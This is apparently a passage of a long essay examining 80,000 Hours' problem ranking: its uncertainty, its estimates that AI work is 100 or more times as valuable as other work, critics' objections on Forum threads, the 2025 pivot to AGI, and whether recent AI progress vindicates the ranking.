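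Unlike the 2016 quiz, the current explanation is written in prose and covers only a few combinations of assumptions. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 can tell from it that they should give AI less weight than the staff do, but not whether they should still rank it first.

80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* also warns that most of the organisation's external advisers share its staff's basic worldview, which could be a source of bias. If that worldview were deeply mistaken, the staff would probably find it hard to discover the mistake and change course. This is a more serious admission than the one about the exact order, because asking more advisers can correct scattered mistakes but does much less to correct a belief that most of them share.

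The staff have also partly cleared up the old confusion about whose views appear on the site. They tell readers to treat most articles as the work of individual authors, but the organisation takes an official position on the lists of problems and careers, even though its staff still disagree about them.

### How can the order be doubtful and the gaps so large?

Alongside these warnings, 80,000 Hours claims that, all else equal, extra work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable in expectation than extra work on many familiar causes, such as education in rich countries. It may seem strange to claim this while being sure that its problem list contains mistakes.

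The two claims are about different comparisons, though. Leaving aside the emerging issues, the list has eight main problems, so it has seven pairs of adjacent problems. If the staff have a 90% chance of ordering each pair correctly, and the chances are independent, they will get the whole list right only 48% of the time, or 8% of the time at Todd's 70%. They can therefore be fairly confident in each comparison and still expect a mistake somewhere in the list.

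A large gap between two problems can remain large despite such mistakes. Suppose an extra person does 1,000 units of good by working on AI, 900 on pandemics and 5 on education in a rich country. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, AI and pandemics might easily be in the wrong order. But even if the correct figures were 450 for pandemics and 10 for education, work on pandemics would still be 45 times as valuable as work on education.

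This reasoning fails if one mistake affects all the top problems. If AGI is a long way off and future generations matter less than the staff think, AI may fall by far more than a factor of two, and pandemics may fall too. Global health would then be a better candidate for the top of the list, and the top might still be far ahead of familiar causes. 80,000 Hours' revised career guide estimates that working on one of the best global health programmes does about 100 times as much good as working on a typical social issue in the United States. Resources go about 20 times as far among the world's poorest people, and choosing an especially good programme multiplies the benefit by perhaps another five. Compared with working on one of the best programmes in a rich country, the staff estimate that the difference is closer to 20 times.

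The guide's estimate for AI is harder to fit with the range on the problem list. The staff think that work on AI risks is "plausibly another 100 times more impactful again" than global health. If work on global health is itself 100 times as valuable as work on a typical American social issue, then work on AI risks is 10,000 times as valuable, which is ten times the top of the range on the problem list. Using 20 instead of 100 for global health still gives 2,000, twice the top of the range. In 2017 the staff did not believe their own scores when these implied a gap of 10,000.

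An endnote explains where the second 100 comes from. The staff start by assuming that AI risk and global health are equally large problems, that AI risk receives 1% as much money, and that the benefits of spending grow logarithmically. An extra dollar would then do about 100 times as much good on AI risk. They raise this estimate because an existential catastrophe could be far worse than the harm from poor health. They lower it because AI risk is harder to make progress on and because extreme estimates tend to shrink on closer study. They end up back at 100, which they describe as an attempt to balance all these considerations.

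The same note includes a rough check. Suppose 10,000 people together lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that saves the equivalent of 80 million lives, or 8,000 for each worker. The staff think this is perhaps 20 times what someone could save by earning to give for global health, and probably an underestimate. However, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed one-percentage-point reduction, which they call plausible but do not derive. If the 10,000 people instead lowered the risk from 10% to 9.9%, each would save 800 lives, only about twice as many as by earning to give for global health.

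The current figure of 100 is much lower than the thousandfold lead that Effective Altruism Concepts reported from the 2016 scores. The staff do not say how much of the fall comes from greater caution and how much from the people and money that AI safety has attracted since then.

Individual circumstances can matter as much as these gaps. The staff write on the problem list that a better-fitting opportunity may well let someone have 100 times the impact, which could cancel an advantage at the lower end of the 100–1,000 range.

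### The 2026 book and the end of the mistakes page

Todd has revised the career guide as a book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, which Penguin Random House scheduled for May 2026. 80,000 Hours calls it a "cause-agnostic introduction", meaning that most of its advice does not depend on which problem a reader chooses. In the fifth chapter, however, Todd favors some problems over others. His article adapted from that chapter presents the ranking in almost the same words as the online guide.

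In the guide, 80,000 Hours describes its top three problems as "nearly tied", which discourages readers from making too much of first place: losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. The staff also think the right person might do even more good by pioneering a newer issue, such as the moral status of digital minds. They say each reader's "personal list" is what matters in the end, and give an exercise for making one. Readers write down two to five problems, ask how they are most likely to be wrong about them, and then investigate those doubts.

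But the guide also calls itself "unabashedly opinionated". The claim that AI work is plausibly 100 times more valuable than global health is in the main text, while most of the reasons to doubt that number are in the endnotes, which many people won't read. Penguin hopes for about 200,000 readers within two years, compared with roughly 60,000 for the version that 80,000 Hours published itself in 2017. Most of the new readers will not have followed a decade of corrections on the Forum. A printed ranking is also harder to revise than a web page, so Todd's article dates the order "as of writing" and links to the latest list.

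The mistakes page no longer tells readers what 80,000 Hours has got wrong since early 2023. 80,000 Hours says it still reflects on its mistakes internally, and refers readers to its organisational reviews for its current public thinking about its activities. But a review of its activities won't necessarily tell readers which old advice to stop following. The June 2025 post explains what changed in the problem list and why, but it presents the changes as updates, and readers can't always tell whether the world had changed or the earlier ranking had been a mistake.

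## Do critics think the corrections were enough?

### Do readers notice the caveats?

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people 80,000 Hours asked for it. In its *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), people whose work the staff respected described what they saw as the organisation's biggest flaws. One thought the career advice was generally good but worried that readers took it "as gospel", because hardly anyone else was advising people in effective altruism. Another complaint was that the staff wrote corrections as though everybody would read them, when most people read a headline and take away something simple.

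If that is right, a correction can be clear and still fail to change most readers' minds. Suppose 1,000 people remember the advice that consulting is a good first job, and 100 of them see the article withdrawing it. Even if the article convinces all 100, the other 900 still believe the old advice.

The contributors also had doubts about the career path ranking itself. One called listing and ranking careers "pretty inaccurate and misleading", because the interesting options lie between the named careers. The best career for a particular reader might also be too narrow to appear on the list, and a warning that the order is uncertain doesn't help that reader.

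Alex Lawsen, then a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, came across the problem in his own work. In a 2023 episode of the organisation's podcast, he went through ten mistakes people make when trying to do good with their careers, and the first was taking its rankings too seriously. He described someone who sees technical AI safety research ranked first and decides they have to do it, which he called a disadvantage of ranked lists. People could be assigned to jobs in ranked order only if the same people were best at everything, so that the most able could fill the top job, the next most able the second, and so on.

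A listener suggested saying on the AI page itself that not everyone should work on AI. Lawsen, who had left by then, replied that no single page could give the right message to every user. He said the second paragraph of the problems page was already "entirely caveat", and the AI article recommended the work only to people "well-placed to contribute". He thought parts of the site had too many caveats and that adding more might be patronising.

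The listener replied that they mostly skipped the caveats in effective altruism writing, which they compared to the fluff in emails. They wanted the staff to write fewer sentences meaning "we're not sure" and more explaining how the advice might harm a reader. This seems right, partly because of a problem Lawsen had described in the interview. If one person thinks an event has a 90% chance and another says only that it is less likely than that, no one can tell whether the second person means 75% or 10%. The phrase "far from confident" leaves readers of the problem list with the same uncertainty.

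Lawsen's better reply was that he thought these mistakes were much more common among people who read a lot of effective altruism material, a small fraction of the site's readers. He and his colleagues had therefore promoted the episode on the Forum and on his Twitter account, which at least sends the correction to the people most likely to need it.

### Does uncertainty mean people should spread out?

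The Forum post that took literally the 2017 warning about the scores also argued that the ranking is highly uncertain, because it depends on probabilities that come from people's beliefs rather than from data. The author expected that 80,000 Hours staff would agree very little if they estimated these probabilities separately. Given this uncertainty, the author argued, people in effective altruism should spread their careers over more problems.

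The author asked readers to imagine 100 histories in which effective altruism started over, and to guess how often it would have settled on the same priorities. An early member who argued hard for one cause could have made that cause permanently larger. The movement's make-up could have had the same effect, since 69% of its members lived in five rich countries. Newcomers might not notice how much of the priority-setting is guesswork, because many arrive through global health, where researchers can test programmes in randomised trials.

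The author's evidence that people were too concentrated was weak. It came mostly from attendees' profiles from a 2022 conference in London, which seemed to show them working largely on movement building, global development, animal welfare and biosecurity. That is already a fair spread, and the author acknowledged that people working on AI were less likely to attend.

The argument that people should spread out across problems because the rankings are uncertain also needs more support. If an estimate of 100 units of good could equally well be 50 or 150, its expected value is still 100, so nobody has a reason to switch problems. Uncertainty changes the best choice when it is a reason to think that large gaps between problems are exaggerated.

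Suppose a typical person would do 100 units of good by working on AI and 10 by working on pandemics. But there is a 50% chance that these estimates are worthless, and in that case the best guess for either job is 20. The expected figures become 60 and 15. AI still comes first, but by a factor of four instead of ten. Someone equally suited to both should still choose AI. Someone who would be six times as productive in pandemic work should now choose pandemics, by 90 to 60, although the original figures favored AI by 100 to 60.

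Diminishing returns are also a reason to spread people across problems. Suppose the good done on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, and nobody is working on either of two problems yet. The best split is then proportional to the problems' importance. A problem four times as important as the other should get 80% of the people, and if doubt cuts the ratio to two, it should get 67%.

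So the critic's conclusion follows if the published gaps are too large, but not from uncertainty alone. In 2017, 80,000 Hours' own staff thought their scores might be too spread out. A commenter similarly argued that if each person must adopt a less confident model than the last person's, people will end up treating all problems as equal. The critic then narrowed the claim, mainly asking people to pay more attention to the wide margins of error that 80,000 Hours already acknowledges.

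The idea of 100 histories suggests another reason for people to spread out across problems. If everyone relies on the same list, they share its mistakes, and there are few people working on other problems who might discover them.

There are still good reasons to rank problems, though they don't justify stating a ranking firmly. Readers have to work on something, and if they picked one of eight problems at random, they would choose the best one 12.5% of the time. A ranking that got first place right only 30% of the time would more than double their chances. Advisers also have to choose which problems to cover. In the discussion of Bowerman's 2025 announcement, a user called Larks pointed out that 80,000 Hours had never covered opera or beach cleanups.

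### Who decides the order, and on what assumptions?

In 2023 Grilo, an admirer of 80,000 Hours who had found effective altruism through it, asked whose ratings went into the rankings and how much weight each person had. Arden Koehler answered that she used her judgement to combine surveys and discussion. Grilo then suggested combining the survey answers with a formula, as forecasting groups do, to see whether the order came out differently. This would take little extra work, since Koehler already collects people's personal rankings.

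Grilo also suggested publishing several rankings, each with its own measure, and guessed what would come first on some of them:

| Measure | Grilo's guess at the top problem |
|---|---|
| Welfare over the next few decades | Farmed animals |
| Economic growth over the next few decades | Global health and development, or other ways to speed up growth |
| Global catastrophic risk over the next few decades | Biological risks |
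| Extinction risk this century | AI |

At the time, 80,000 Hours ranked climate change fifth and left farmed animals and global health out of its top problems, although Grilo thought both were more likely than climate change to top one of these lists. Separate rankings would show readers how far AI's first place depends on what they want to achieve. But a reader can take only one job at a time, so they would still have to do the hard part of weighing the lists against each other.

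Another user asked Koehler how she balanced advisers' expertise against their values. She had no formal method. She said it was usually hard to find experts whom the staff knew and trusted and who would give up their time, and that people who shared the organisation's values tended to be more excited to help. An article on software engineering needs good engineers, whatever their values. Relying on people with shared values is more worrying for a ranking of world problems, because the advisers can end up agreeing with the staff even if nobody decides to leave sceptics out.

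A university teacher in the same discussion was wary of sending students to 80,000 Hours if they did not share its longtermist views. The teacher asked whether the staff had considered the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that longtermists often overstate what one person's work can achieve. People can secure a very long future only if they reduce the risk of extinction now and the risk stays low for a very long time afterwards.

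If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 20% this century but 1% in every later century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number from 80 to 100. The gain is 20 centuries instead of one, entirely because the later centuries are safer.

Koehler replied that the staff had discussed Thorstad's argument. She thought reducing existential risk was still very valuable but probably not of "astronomical" value, so the staff could not treat risk reduction as a complete test of what should be a top priority. The teacher thought she had understated the criticism, which was that risk reduction ranks so far above other causes only because of implausible assumptions about later risks. Neither gave a figure for how much the ranking should change.

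The staff could reply that AI might kill people who are alive today. When this came up in 2025, the Forum user Michael Dickens agreed that people can care about extinction without longtermism. But he argued that making it the top priority probably does require something like longtermism, because work on factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term, and the best global health charities probably do too. Koehler thought the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without relying on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, though she accepted that this might require some concern for future beings.

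### What happens to people who followed the old advice?

In the comments on Koehler's 2019 post about job-search frustration, a user complained that 80,000 Hours kept contradicting itself and leaving the old version up. The critic said the staff took a year to link an old article on flexible career capital to the 2017 review that contradicted it, and did so only after the critic pointed out the conflict. 80,000 Hours added a warning to another old article on the same day that the critic mentioned it.

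The critic's deeper worry was that the staff's views had changed so much in five to ten years that readers might be unable to train for the jobs that would be short of people five to ten years later. Someone might prepare for operations work at an effective altruism organisation, then find the field full and have to take a similar job at an ordinary business. In the critic's view, that person might have done more good, and been happier, by following a conventional career and donating.

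Koehler replied that most of the advice was robust. A person who trains for government work on AI policy and finds the field crowded can move to a think tank or another area of technology policy. She thought that even if the advice turns out not to be the best possible, it will probably leave people close to the best place to be. She added that if a path is crowded because many people took the advice, that is good news for the world.

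One critic argued that 80,000 Hours has a duty not to leave people who trust it worse off, for example because they can't get a job, even if the world gains overall. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours answered that the organisation took its responsibility to users seriously, and that readers should change course more gradually because its recommendations were imperfect and could change. He preferred to add warnings to old pages rather than delete them, and said that reviewing them took time away from new research.

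Koehler's reply is most convincing for skills that many employers want, and less so for people without savings or for narrow training, which the staff had begun to encourage. In an earlier Forum discussion, the same critic had complained that the site gave little concrete help with backup plans, and that its examples included moving back in with parents and sleeping on a friend's sofa. Nobody in the 2019 exchange had figures on how people who followed the abandoned advice had fared, so both sides relied on hypothetical cases.

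### Was the 2025 announcement more honest?

Careful wording can also hide a view that staff hold strongly. When Bowerman announced the focus on AGI, Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, wrote that he and other organisers already felt uneasy about sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours. They had presented it as offering advice on every kind of effective altruism career while knowing how much it favoured AI.

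Nick Laing thought the new focus was a mistake and said the earlier site had at least given an impression of openness. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda thought the change was an improvement. He wrote that if the staff had strong views about where their advice led, honesty was far better than "the mere appearance of openness".

Another commenter, Jason, thought this skipped an earlier question, how hard an adviser should steer people. An adviser must settle that first and then be honest about it. A therapist, for example, can hold firm opinions and keep them out of sessions without deceiving anyone. 80,000 Hours had never been neutral in the way a therapist is, but Jason saw it moving from making decisions together with readers towards recruiting them for the jobs it thought best.

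Zach Groff, who works on AI full-time and also considers it the most pressing problem, still objected that the top cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to go "all-in" on a single cause, especially an organisation that attracts people through a general interest in doing good. Koehler agreed that it was "not certain or obvious" that AI came first, but said that it was the organisation's best guess and that readers needed to hear it.

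A newcomer to the movement wrote in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the new focus might be justified, but was wary of how little transparency and outside input the decision had involved.

A harsher response, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, accuses 80,000 Hours of "effectively saying the analysis is done". It argues that defending the organisation as now more honest misses the point. If the aim was always to get people to work on AI, being open about it is an improvement. But if the aim was to help people do the most good, comparing problems mattered too, because someone might find a flaw in the case for AI or be much better suited to helping animals. Koehler replied that she also saw some concerning signs and would love more research comparing causes. She thought it was hard to stay open to changing one's mind while pursuing a chosen plan with enough focus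 to succeed.

Some commenters on the announcement proposed practical tests of that openness. One wanted the podcast to interview more well-informed sceptics of the staff's views on AGI. Another wanted 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to a broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. Readers would learn more from such a public threshold than from a general promise to reconsider.

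### Has AI progress proved the ranking right?

AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd had underestimated it too, even though his March 2025 article had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and many readers had accused him of believing company hype.

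Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and urges people to work on AI, so having underestimated it is not an awkward mistake for him. The errors also varied by question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low.

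Expectations about AGI had moved much further. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours noted in the 2025 discussion that forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected AGI around 2056–2058 when asked in March 2022, and now expected it in 2030. David Mathers objected that the Metaculus question counted a system as AGI if it passed a few tests, including assembling a model car, and Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre proxy. But a shift of more than 25 years on the same question still shows how much forecasters had changed their minds.

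This supports the judgement that AI would matter enormously during the careers of people who read the list in 2016. Someone who took it seriously then and spent five years retraining would have been ready by 2021, well before most people had thought about AI.

Rapid progress is weaker evidence that AI is as dangerous as the ranking assumed. Groff pointed out that AGI could be closer even if the case for existential risk is no stronger. Another commenter noted that forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected fast progress but still thought extinction was unlikely, so even faster progress should raise their estimates, but perhaps not by much.

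It also doesn't show that the recommended careers helped. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that 80,000 Hours had done harm by encouraging talented people to join AI companies and improve them from within, because the companies gained a reputation for caring about safety but kept racing to develop AI. He saw no credible way to develop AGI safely and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for stopping it. Koehler was less pessimistic than Miller about developing AGI safely, but more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to stop. If Miller is right, AI could belong at the top of the problem ranking even though some of the jobs recommended for working on it made the problem worse.

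The staff could have been right about AI and still have been wrong to be as confident as they sounded in 2016, just as someone who is 99% sure that a coin will land heads is overconfident even if it does. The staff have said that even in 2020 most of them would not have predicted that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, so they can't have ranked AI first mainly because they expected fast progress. They relied more on the importance of future generations and on a risk of severe catastrophe that they put at about 10% within 100 years. If that risk were spread evenly, each decade would carry about a 1% chance of catastrophe, so both a believer in the 10% figure and a sceptic would have expected ten years without one.
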